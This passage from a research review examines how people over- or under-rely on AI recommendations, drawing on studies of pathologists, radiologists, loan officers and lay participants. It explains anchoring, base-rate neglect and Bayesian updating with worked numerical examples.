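| Ten-second limit | 15.3 | 12.2 |

To count errors that the AI might have caused, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one form of genetic testing requires. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, experts switched from the side they had chosen alone to the AI's side. These switches corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. The 38 harmful changes, about 7% of all assisted estimates, are the paper's measure of automation bias.

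Nineteen of the harmful changes happened under the time limit and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without.

The denominator of the 7% figure includes estimates for which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate would be higher if it covered only cases in which the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI, because experts sometimes give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, and nobody in this experiment did the second round unaided.

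It is also unclear whether any of the experts knowingly gave up a correct judgement. They had made their original estimates at least two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. In the second round, they saw the AI's figure along with the image, so they may not have formed an independent opinion a second time. Jovchevski and colleagues interpret these cases as people deferring despite having reached the right answer themselves, but the experts could equally have reached a different answer because the AI's figure was in front of them.

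#### How far the estimates moved towards the AI

An expert can cross the threshold without deferring to the AI. Suppose a pathologist thinks 20% of the cells are tumour cells, the AI estimates 36%, and the true figure is 15%. If she settles on the average, 28%, she has weighted the two estimates equally, but the change still counts as harmful.

Experts in the experiment did something close to this on average. Rosbach and colleagues' 2026 paper adds a separate analysis of *anchoring*, the tendency of a judgement to stay too close to a number that the person has seen. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each assisted estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's:

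assisted estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Without a time limit, the weights were 0.57 for the expert's own estimate and 0.41 for the AI's. With the limit, they were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

A weight of 0.44 isn't obviously too high, because research cited by Rosbach and colleagues suggests that people should generally give well-meant, independent advice about half the weight, although they usually give it only about 30%. A stronger sign of bias is that experts moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was further from the truth than their own. They moved less in those cases, so they could partly tell good advice from bad.

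Some of the 0.44 may not reflect the AI's influence. The expert's two estimates and the AI's estimate all depend on what is in the image, so the AI's estimate would help to predict the expert's second answer even if the expert had never seen it. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that such weights are hard to interpret when the person and the adviser have the same information.

#### Experience and confidence

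Rosbach and colleagues also asked which experts relied on the AI most. They scored each estimate from 0, for ignoring the AI, to 1, for adopting its figure. The average was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-band scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. This could mean experienced pathologists are better at resisting bad advice, but they may also resist good advice. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners.

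The experts rated their confidence in every estimate on a five-point scale. Each extra point of confidence when they worked alone was associated with 0.03 less reliance on the AI, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. Each extra point when they worked with the AI was associated with 0.08 more reliance. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI may follow it more closely, but giving an answer that matches the AI's could also make people more confident.

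### Whether it is rational to give way when unsure

Perhaps the pathologists who changed their answers had been unsure of them in the first place. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss this objection, which a reviewer of their paper raised. Someone who doubts her own estimate and has seen the system do well may have good reason to prefer the system's answer. If such cases don't count as bias, strong automation bias would be limited to people who follow advice they are confident is wrong, and a sceptic might doubt that there are any such people.

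The link between low confidence and reliance in the pathology experiment gives the objection a little support, but it was calculated from all the estimates, not just the 38 harmful changes. A better test would check how confident the experts were in those 38 answers before they changed them.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply first that self-confidence is not part of what overtrust means. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do, which one can check by seeing whether the resulting decisions are correct. Low self-confidence may cause someone to trust a system too much, but it does not determine how much trust the system deserves.

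Whether deference is rational depends on how the system compares with the person. Feeling unsure does not make a system reliable, but a person's confidence can be evidence of how the two compare. Suppose a pathologist and a system disagree on 100 images that she finds difficult, and the system is right on 70 of them. If she cannot tell which 70, she should follow it every time. She will give up 30 correct answers, and anyone who judged her trust by the outcome would count each of them as strong automation bias.

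Judging by outcomes therefore doesn't answer the objection. The results of deferring across many similar cases would be more informative. In the pathology experiment, the AI was right in 29 of the 67 changes, or 43%, which suggests that deferring did not help on this measure. With only 67 cases, though, chance could easily explain the difference from 50%.

#### The loan officer

The second reply from Jovchevski and colleagues, an imagined case, works better. A loan officer assesses a small-business owner whose income is irregular but legitimate. He thinks she is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. An AI system rates her as high risk. The officer knows the system's data include too few people who live on short-term work, but he follows its rating because the system has usually been accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues say that if his decision proves incorrect, it was biased, because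 he had good reason not to trust the system that much in this case.

Some made-up numbers show why his general experience is a poor guide. Suppose the system gives a high-risk rating to 80% of borrowers who will default and 10% of those who won't, a likelihood ratio of 8. Among people with irregular incomes, the figures are 80% and 60%, a ratio of only 1.3. If the officer's prior probability of default is 10%, the general figures would raise it to 47%, but the figures for irregular incomes raise it to only 13%. He can therefore have good reason to give the rating little weight even if he is quite unsure about the applicant.

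The case shows that low confidence does not always excuse deference. The officer was at fault because he knew of a specific weakness and made no allowance for it. He would be at fault even if the decision had proved correct, because he would have ignored the same warning if the applicant had later defaulted.

The objection still holds for someone who has no such warning, so to identify strong automation bias, researchers need to know what reasons the person had to doubt the advice. The pathology experts had some reason to doubt it, because the screen showed which cells the system had detected. They could have noticed that it had mistaken other cells for tumour cells, though they had only ten seconds to do so.

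### A game in which players ignored their own predictions

The sceptic also doubted that anyone follows advice while confident that it is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with an experiment from *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil et al., 2024), which used a version of the trust game from behavioural economics. In the version that Schreck and colleagues outlined beforehand, the first player receives some money and either keeps it or hands all of it to the second player. The experimenters triple any money handed over. The second player then either keeps everything or returns half, which leaves the first player with one and a half times the original amount.

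Players had a new partner in each of six rounds. The first player could see the partner's past behaviour and judged how likely the partner was to cooperate. In the fourth round, some players also received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or an expert.

In a study by Jovchevski and colleagues, some players thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate. Of these players, 6% handed over their money without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged them to cooperate. Advice from an expert had no measurable effect. The word "AI" therefore seems to have made some people act against a prediction they had just made.

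Handing over the money increases the first player's expected winnings only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to return half. A player who puts that chance at 10% would need advice with a likelihood ratio of more than 18 to change her mind. Such strong advice would be surprising, because the advice was based on the partner's past choices, which she had already seen. Schreck and colleagues add that players receive advice only once, so they have no experience suggesting it is better than their own judgement.

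Some players may still have cooperated without believing the AI's prediction. Handing over the money triples it, which is generous even if the other player returns none of it, and the advice may have encouraged people who were tempted to take the risk. The participants were also lay people recruited through a paid research website. Judging a stranger's past moves in a game is very different from reading an image after years of training as a pathologist.

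The AI label does not always have this effect. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people from the same website to decide whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance that was supposedly from either humans or an AI and was correct half the time. Participants agreed with the guidance on an average of 48.4 faces when it was attributed to AI and 46.9 when it was attributed to humans, a difference that could be due to chance. They agreed with correct guidance on about 13 more faces than with incorrect guidance, so they were clearly also using their own judgement.

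Within the group that received AI guidance, however, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Among those who received human guidance, people who trusted others more did no worse. This is consistent with overtrust affecting some people more than others. But the experimenters measured these attitudes rather than changing them, so other differences between people who like AI and those who don't may explain the result.

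### Confidence that follows the machine's

Deferring when unsure makes sense only if people's doubts are a reasonable guide to when they are wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that an AI system can change how sure people feel. They had 270 people predict other people's incomes in three rounds of 40 cases each. Participants worked with an AI in the second round and alone in the other two. The AI displayed a confidence level for each of its predictions, and participants reported their confidence in their own.

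Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's in the second round, and the effect persisted after the AI was gone. The drift was smaller when participants learned immediately whether each decision was correct. Li and colleagues relate the drift to imitation. Earlier experiments had found that people who make decisions together come to report more similar levels of confidence.

Experts can come to over-rely on a system if their confidence falls while their ability stays the same. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of difficult scans, and knows it, when she starts working with a system that is right on 70% and reports 70% confidence. If her own confidence drifts down to 70%, she will see no reason to prefer her answer when they disagree, although she is still the better reader. If it drifts any lower, the usual advice to defer when less sure than the system would lead her to over-rely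 on it.

Confidence alignment can also cause under-reliance. A system that reports 95% confidence when it is right 80% of the time might make a mediocre radiologist so sure of herself that she rejects its good advice. Alignment therefore makes people's confidence a worse guide to when they should defer, which can lead them to defer too much or too little.

The participants were not experts, and people with years of practice may have a more stable sense of their own ability. But many experts rarely find out whether they were right, and Li and colleagues found more drift under that condition. The pathology experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with the AI's help. Their accuracy also improved, so at least some of the added confidence was probably justified.

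### Distrust of algorithms

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people often abandon a good algorithm, which would be unlikely if they trusted machines too much in general. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the forecasts of an algorithm or of a person. Those who had seen the algorithm at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

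One explanation is that people expect a machine to be perfect but make allowances for a human. Control may matter too. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the algorithm perform either preferred it to human judgement or had no preference. These results therefore do not show a general dislike of algorithms, and a person can trust a system too much at first and too little later. Both errors could come from the same unrealistic expectation that the system will not make mistakes.

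Logg and colleagues ran experiments on people who had no information about past performance. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Participants moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people.

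People's attachment to their own opinions explains part of the apparent aversion to algorithms. In another of these experiments, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Someone who rejects a computer's advice may therefore be overconfident without being averse to computers.

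#### Experts who ignored good advice

The experiment most relevant to professional decisions, by Logg and colleagues, compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed a man's weight and made three forecasts about business and world politics, then revised their answers after receiving advice. Members of the public relied more on the advice when told it came from an algorithm. The professionals relied little on the advice, whatever its source, and moved their answers less than the typical 30% of the way toward it.

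The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm, but about as accurate when it came from humans. This result rests on only three forecasts, and one piece of advice was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyberattack, and the sanctions were imposed. The professionals were also only moderately experienced forecasters. They rated how often they made forecasts at work at 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the public. But the low weight they gave to advice is clear evidence that expertise can lead to under-reliance.

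The pathology experts seem to have given the AI much more weight, perhaps partly because people expect computers to be good at counting cells. Timing may also matter. The national-security professionals received the advice just after committing to an answer, while the pathologists saw the AI's estimate alongside the image, at least two weeks after giving their own.

In a 2021 experiment, doctors with more expertise rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Bad advice still led to worse diagnoses, whether the label named an AI or a human. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data-protection authority, similarly suggests that the doctors may have been influenced because they had not made up their own minds first, rather than because they deferred to the algorithm. If so, experts can be misled by a system's bad advice even when they distrust the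 system.

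## Weighing the recommendation wrongly: base rates, anchors and double counting

A doctor can read every result, have no particular faith in the software, and still rely on it too much because she combines the evidence badly. Suppose she knows that only 5% of patients like hers have a tumour, and the system flags the scan. She considers both facts but gives the flag far too much weight in her estimate. Psychologists documented errors of this kind long before hospitals had software to read X-rays.

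### Over-reliance as base rate neglect

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that many instances of over-reliance are *base rate neglect*, judging a probability from the evidence in a case while ignoring or underweighting the prior probability. In Kahneman's example, a hiring specialist reads a compelling CV and predicts that the candidate will stay for three years, without asking how many managers in that field do. If few stay that long, even a very good CV should leave some doubt. Users can make the same mistake with a recommendation if they judge how good the evidence is and forget how likely the outcome was beforehand.

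Mikhaylova and colleagues describe two ways people neglect base rates. Some treat all the possibilities as equally likely, which for a yes-or-no question means a prior of 50%. Others mistake the recall for the posterior, so when a system flags 90% of tumours, they conclude that a flagged patient has a 90% chance of having one. Doctors make this second mistake with ordinary tests too. Von Felten and colleagues use the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but physicians sometimes estimate 80%.

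If 5% of patients have a disease, and a system flags 90% of them and 10% of healthy patients, a flagged patient has a 32% chance of having the disease. A doctor who mistakes the system's 90% recall for this probability will put it at 90%. So will one who assumes a 50% prior, because 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, acting is justified only when the probability is above 50%. Either doctor will therefore act on all 140 flags in every 1,000 patients, although 95 of the flagged patients are healthy and the flag alone does not justify acting on any of them.

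The two mistakes lead to the same answer here only because the recall and the false-positive rate add up to 100%. If the system wrongly flagged 30% of healthy patients, a doctor who mistook recall for the posterior would still answer 90%, while one who assumed a 50% prior would answer 75%; the correct answer would be about 14%. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022), which measures the bias among students on an introductory machine-learning course, describes a test that detects every case of a disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. After a positive result, mistaking recall for the posterior would give a 100% probability of disease, and assuming a 50% prior would give about 95%.

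Neglecting the base rate can also cause under-reliance. When the system labels a scan "no tumour", a doctor who assumes a 50% prior estimates a 10% chance of a tumour, although the true figure is about 0.6%. She may order tests for patients who hardly need them. If 80% of patients have a condition, a flag makes it 97% likely, but she will estimate only 90%. People who neglect base rates therefore rely too much on recommendations that report something rare and too little on those that report something common, whereas overtrust would make them rely too much on both.

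Researchers cannot tell from a single answer whether a doctor neglected the base rate or overtrusted the flag. A doctor who answers 90% may have used the 5% base rate correctly but treated the flag as having a likelihood ratio of 171 instead of 9, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 9 to 1. Researchers can tell the two errors apart by changing the base rate. If it is 50%, the doctor who neglects it still answers 90%, which is now correct, while the doctor who overtrusts the flag answers more than 99%.

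They could also test people with a useless system, which flags half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones. A flag should leave the probability of illness at 5%, but someone who assumes a 50% prior would say 50%. Mikhaylova and colleagues report that earlier research on judgement without AI found something similar. When evidence was unreliable, people lowered their estimates but did not shift them towards the base rate. They seemed to have judged how good the evidence was instead of how likely the outcome was.

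### Whether better accuracy makes neglect worse

Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* that improving a system's accuracy alone may make over-reliance worse. The tumour example, with the prior kept at 5% throughout, shows when this would be true.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Warranted belief after a flag | Belief if recall is mistaken for the posterior | Belief with an assumed 50% prior |
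|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 32% | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 10% | 34% | 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 1% | 83% | 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 84% | 99% | 99% |

If only the recall rises, to 99%, a doctor who mistakes it for the posterior becomes more confident with almost no justification, and her error grows from 58 percentage points to about 65. If the false-positive rate also falls to 1%, her error shrinks to about 15 points. For a doctor who assumes a 50% prior, better recall doesn't widen the gap. Of these cases, the claim therefore holds only when recall alone improves and the doctor mistakes it for the posterior.

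A larger error in a doctor's belief does not necessarily lead to worse decisions. If she always follows the system, she makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 patients with the original version, about 96 with the better recall, and 10 when both rates improve. The extra confidence does harm when it changes what she does. Suppose she orders a biopsy if she thinks a tumour is 90% likely, but operates immediately if she thinks it is more than 95% likely. After the upgrade to 99% recall, she would operate on flagged patients without a biopsy, and about two thirds of them would have no tumour.

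### A habit or an occasional lapse

The 2026 paper also reanalyses experimental data from a study of forensic decision-making. Mikhaylova and colleagues conclude that the biased reasoning may occur case by case rather than as a stable tendency of the person. If so, a forensic laboratory could not rely on identifying and retraining the examiners prone to it, and would have to support every examiner on every case.

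However, a stable habit can produce errors in some cases and not in others. Ignoring the prior causes no error when the prior happens to be 50%, so an examiner who always assumes 50-50 will look like a good Bayesian in some cases and be 58 points off in others. An examiner who used the prior in one case and ignored it in another with a similar prior would be stronger evidence of occasional lapses. Even that could happen by chance if she had a constant tendency to neglect the prior about half of the time.

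### Three diseases and a system that saw dengue everywhere

Von Felten and colleagues tested how base rate neglect interacts with a biased system. They recruited 46 UK residents online, most of whom had little medical knowledge. Participants diagnosed 120 fictional patients who had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten symptoms that do not clearly point to any one disease. The instructions described the cold as the most prevalent human disease, influenza as common, and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. For each patient, participants made a diagnosis, saw the system's, and could then change their own.

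Half of the recommendations came from a *balanced* model, trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other half came from an *unbalanced* model, trained mostly on dengue cases, which diagnosed dengue too often. The experimenters chose 30 correct and 30 incorrect recommendations from each model, so that both appeared equally accurate. They did not tell the participants how the training data differed.

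Von Felten and colleagues' statistical model implies roughly these numbers of dengue diagnoses for every 100 diagnoses of a cold:

| System | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 63 | 50 |
| Unbalanced | 70 | 110 |

Before they saw any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so von Felten and colleagues conclude that they did not neglect dengue's base rate. But people who took "very rare" seriously would almost never diagnose dengue from such ordinary symptoms, so participants seem to have used the base rate but given it much too little weight. They also diagnosed influenza about as often as a cold, which von Felten and colleagues regard as neglect.

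Participants using the unbalanced system diagnosed dengue more often than a cold, as expected if they accepted its advice without considering how rare dengue is. But they resisted this system much more than participants resisted the balanced one. When the unbalanced system was right, they corrected only 12% of their initial mistakes, compared with 55% for the balanced system. When it was wrong, they kept 75% of their correct answers, compared with 58%. Base-rate neglect alone doesn't predict this resistance. Von Felten and colleagues think that some participants noticed the system's bias and stopped listening to it even when it was right. If so, knowing that dengue is rare may have helped them notice.

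Participants' first answers, given before they saw the system's advice, also changed over time. They became more likely to diagnose dengue while working with the unbalanced system and less likely to while working with the balanced one. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the system's bias adding to human bias. Some of the change could be reasonable, though, because frequent dengue diagnoses could mean either that the system was faulty or that there was an outbreak, and participants had no feedback to tell them which.

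The base rates in the instructions did not match those in the experiment, which makes the results harder to interpret. The three diseases were about equally common among the balanced system's patients, so anyone who followed the instructions and rarely diagnosed dengue would have misdiagnosed many of them. Von Felten and colleagues also acknowledge that anchoring could explain part of the pattern.

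### Starting from the wrong number

In anchoring, a person starts from the first value available and adjusts it for everything else they know, but stops too soon. Suppose the evidence as a whole warrants a 20% probability of a tumour, but a doctor sees the system's figure of 80% first. She then considers the patient's age, a blood result and how rare such tumours are, lowers her estimate each time, and stops at 50%. Unlike someone who neglects the base rate, she has taken it into account, but her overall adjustment is too small.

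If she had settled on 20% before seeing the system's figure, her own estimate would have been the anchor, and she might have adjusted it too little even if the system's figure reflected important information she lacked. Anchoring can therefore cause over-reliance when the recommendation arrives with the case (which researchers call *AI-first*) and under-reliance when it arrives only after the person has recorded a judgement (*AI-second*, which Mikhaylova and colleagues call "AI-follow").

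Researchers can use this difference to separate anchoring from neglect. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence does not affect the result, because multiplying the prior odds by the same likelihood ratios gives the same product in any order. Someone who ignores base rates will also ignore them in either order. If two groups receive the same cases and recommendations in different orders, and the order changes their final judgements, neglect alone cannot explain the change.

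*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two mock-trial experiments in which participants judged a defendant's guilt from testimonies, either before or after seeing an AI's assessment. When the AI was wrong, judgements made before seeing its assessment were closer to what the testimonies indicated than judgements made after. This difference alone is not evidence of anchoring, because a good Bayesian who did not know that the advice was wrong would also have moved towards it. Evidence of anchoring requires comparing the two groups after both have seen the advice.

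In the experiment on predicting re-arrest that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's relied on it more appropriately than those who did not. This fits anchoring, but people who have to commit to a prediction may also look at the case more carefully, which could produce the same result.

Experimenters could rule out attention as an explanation by showing people a number they know is random. The number contains no information, so any effect it has on their estimates is anchoring. Experimenters could also give people extra time, which should help someone who is still adjusting but not someone who never thinks of the base rate.

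An impression can act as an anchor, just as a number can. Mikhaylova and colleagues cite papers by Mahsan Nourani and others (2021) and Charvi Rastogi and others (2022) that relate over-reliance to anchoring. According to von Felten and colleagues, Nourani's group showed that a positive first impression of an AI system can increase over-reliance later. A radiologist who sees a system succeed on its first ten scans and then discounts its failures has anchored on her opinion of the system, regardless of the probability it gives for the current scan. This is close to overtrust, and anchoring explains how the trust became excessive.

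#### People who start from their own estimate

A large experiment suggests that people who have already made their own estimate keep much of it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed each of 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is how information is produced, which users of an AI system often don't know.) Participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, using a slider with no starting value to avoid anchoring them. An "AI Assistant" then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of first and final estimates.

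On average, participants moved seven percentage points towards the recommendation. Among participants who received the same recommendation, each extra 10 points in the first estimate was associated with at least 7 extra points in the final one. If they had ignored their priors completely, the first estimate would have made no difference, so this is evidence against total neglect. However, the priors were impressions of individual faces. Participants did not know what share of the people they judged were over 21, so they had no base rate to neglect.

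People did not follow Bayes' rule either. Under that rule, a recommendation with a likelihood ratio of 9 should raise a probability of 50% to 90%, but a probability of 1% only to about 8%, so someone who is nearly certain should hardly change their estimate. Kovach and colleagues instead found that people changed their estimates most when the recommendation contradicted a first estimate close to 0% or 100%, less when their first estimate was near the middle of the scale, and hardly at all when the recommendation confirmed an extreme estimate.

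Two simpler models fitted these data better on average than a flexible version of Bayes' rule that allows people to give too much or too little weight to both the prior and the advice. In one, a person finds the belief closest to their own that is consistent with the recommendation, then moves part of the way towards it. If someone initially gives "Over 21" a 10% chance and the recommendation is "More likely Over 21", the nearest consistent belief is 50%. A person who moves a quarter of the way ends at 20%. Someone who starts at 60% already agrees and stays there.

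This looks like anchoring on one's own estimate, but Kovach and colleagues caution that a formula's fit to the data does not show which psychological process produced them. Participants also varied, and fewer than half showed a clear point beyond which agreement from the AI no longer influenced them.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The most important evidence against a general tendency to overweight recommendations comes from radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from real past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities for various conditions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had none of this history, which included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering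 the X-ray.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the combined assessments of five experienced specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, but seeing the clinical history did.

The radiologists moved their probabilities towards the AI's predictions, so they had not simply ignored it. They did better with its help when its predictions were very certain and worse when they were uncertain. The advice also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the performance of those who were confident. A Bayesian with correct beliefs about the AI would not do worse on average in any of these situations, because they could ignore advice that added nothing.

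To find out what had gone wrong, Agarwal and colleagues adapted a generalisation of Bayes' rule that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. In simplified form:

posterior odds = (odds from one's own information)^*a* × (AI's likelihood ratio)^*b*

Under Bayes' rule, *a* and *b* both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio for the AI's prediction is conditional on what the radiologist already knows. If *b* is too low relative to *a*, the radiologist underweights the AI's prediction, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. They call the opposite "automation bias", but they mean only that the advice gets too much weight, whereas Mosier and Skitka's use of the term also covers whether someone stopped looking for other evidence.

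The model that best described the radiologists combined automation neglect with *signal dependence neglect*. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, but they also treated it as independent of their own reading. Because both came largely from the same X-ray, they counted part of the evidence twice.

#### Too little weight and too much influence

The two errors can occur together, as in the earlier example of a doctor and a system that make many of the same mistakes. After the doctor's own reading puts the probability of a tumour at 50%, the system's flag should multiply the odds by only about 1.2 instead of 9.

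| How the doctor treats the system's flag | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for the overlap | 1.2 | 55% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 9 | 90% |
| Treats it as independent, with *b* = 0.5 | 3 | 75% |

In the last row, the doctor gives the flag much less weight than its general record would justify, so one could say she neglects the automation. But the recommendation still influences her too much for this patient, because she moves to 75% when 55% is warranted.

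Suppose surgery is justified only if a tumour is at least 70% likely, and she would otherwise order another test. She would order the test if she didn't have the system, but with it she operates whenever both of them flag the scan, and 72 of those 160 patients are healthy. The system's recommendation has made her decisions worse even though she discounted it.

Agarwal and colleagues show that automation neglect alone cannot make useful advice harmful, because someone who only underweights the advice still gains something from it. The advice can become harmful when people mistake dependent evidence for independent evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a theoretical model, where more information never harms a rational decision-maker but can harm one who overlooks how much the AI's information duplicates their own.

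This would help explain why confident radiologists did worse with the AI. A radiologist who has confidently and correctly read an X-ray learns little from an uncertain AI reading of the same image. If she treats that reading as new evidence, she will shift away from the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most patients would be better off if either the radiologist or the AI decided alone.

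The experiment cannot establish how often experts neglect base rates, because the AI gave probabilities rather than labels, and a calibrated probability already contains the base rate. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish radiologists who reasoned badly from those who reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. Experts in other fields may weigh advice differently. For example, the pathology experts who estimated tumour-cell percentages gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own.

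### How much base rate neglect can explain

The proposal by Mikhaylova and colleagues predicts that over-reliance should be worst when a system flags something rare, as in fraud searches and many screening programmes. It also predicts how large the error should be.

The proposal explains less about why people ignore the prior. One doctor may never think to ask how common a tumour is, and another may know it is rare but give that no weight. Both end up at 90%. The first doctor's problem is attention, and telling her the base rate might be enough to correct it. The second has already considered the rate, so she needs help combining it with the flag. Mikhaylova and colleagues' account covers both, because they apply it to users who accept a suggestion "without evaluating further relevant information".

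The usual psychological explanation of base-rate neglect also fits recommendations rather poorly. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), describe an experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which participants judged whether someone picked at random from a group was an engineer or a lawyer. They had a vivid description of the person and a plain statistic on how many engineers and lawyers were in the group. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people judge by how closely such a description resembles a typical engineer or lawyer, and so ignore the statistic.

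With a machine-learning system, the neglected evidence can be the more vivid. A doctor may follow a terse label and disregard the patient's description of the symptoms. This is not base-rate neglect in the ordinary sense. Bayes' rule still applies, because the doctor can include the symptoms in her prior, but resemblance to a typical case no longer explains why she left them out.

Showing that a particular expert neglected the base rate also requires knowing what her prior should have been. The base rate depends on which patients count as similar. A tumour might be present in 5% of all patients scanned but in 30% of those with a lump, and an experienced doctor may have noticed something that makes even 30% too low. If she puts the probability of a tumour at 90% after a flag with a likelihood ratio of 9, she may have ignored the base rate, or she may have had good reason to put this patient's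 chance at 50% before the flag.

Researchers also need to know how strong the expert thinks the recommendation is. Kovach and colleagues point out that when people don't know how an AI system produces its recommendations, there is no single correct Bayesian answer to compare their judgments with. Someone who doesn't know a system's false-positive rate can't apply Bayes' rule without guessing it, and different guesses lead to different posteriors.

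In court, there may be no relevant statistics for calculating a prior. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, think this can be overcome, because they understand a probability as a coherent expression of what the decision-maker knows. They want the forensic expert to report only the likelihood ratio and the court to set the prior odds from the circumstances of the case. Two judges could then start with priors of 5% and 50%, hear the same evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, and end at 32% and 90% without either making a mistake in reasoning. Asking each judge for a prior before she hears the evidence would show whether she updated it correctly, but not whether the prior itself was sensible.

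## Doctors: how often wrong advice changes a diagnosis

Researchers usually measure how often doctors follow wrong advice by planting the errors themselves. The best-known experiment of this kind used mammograms, which radiologists sort into numbered categories by how suspicious they look, using a standard scale called BI-RADS. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

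| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These very large differences include both the harm from wrong suggestions and, presumably, the benefit of right ones. The experiment can't separate the two because it had no group that worked without suggestions. If, for example, inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions added about 15 percentage points and wrong ones took away about 45.

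In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that no patient's care depended on the ratings and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. The high error rate exaggerates the total harm, because doctors using those systems would receive wrong advice less often. But it may understate how readily doctors accept each error, because a dozen mistakes gave participants reason to be on guard.

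Doctors accepted computers' mistakes long before the current systems existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. The evidence of automation bias in cancer detection that Lyell and Coiera reviewed in 2017 also predates these systems.

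In a recent eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that the readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked at these cases less often and for less time when using the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared the readers with their own unaided performance. Its results suggest that some omission errors happen because people stop searching.

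### The same mistakes with a human label

A radiologist who accepts a bad suggestion may be deferring to a machine or simply taking advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two in *Do as AI say*. In that experiment, mentioned earlier, doctors with more expertise gave advice lower ratings when it was labeled as coming from AI.

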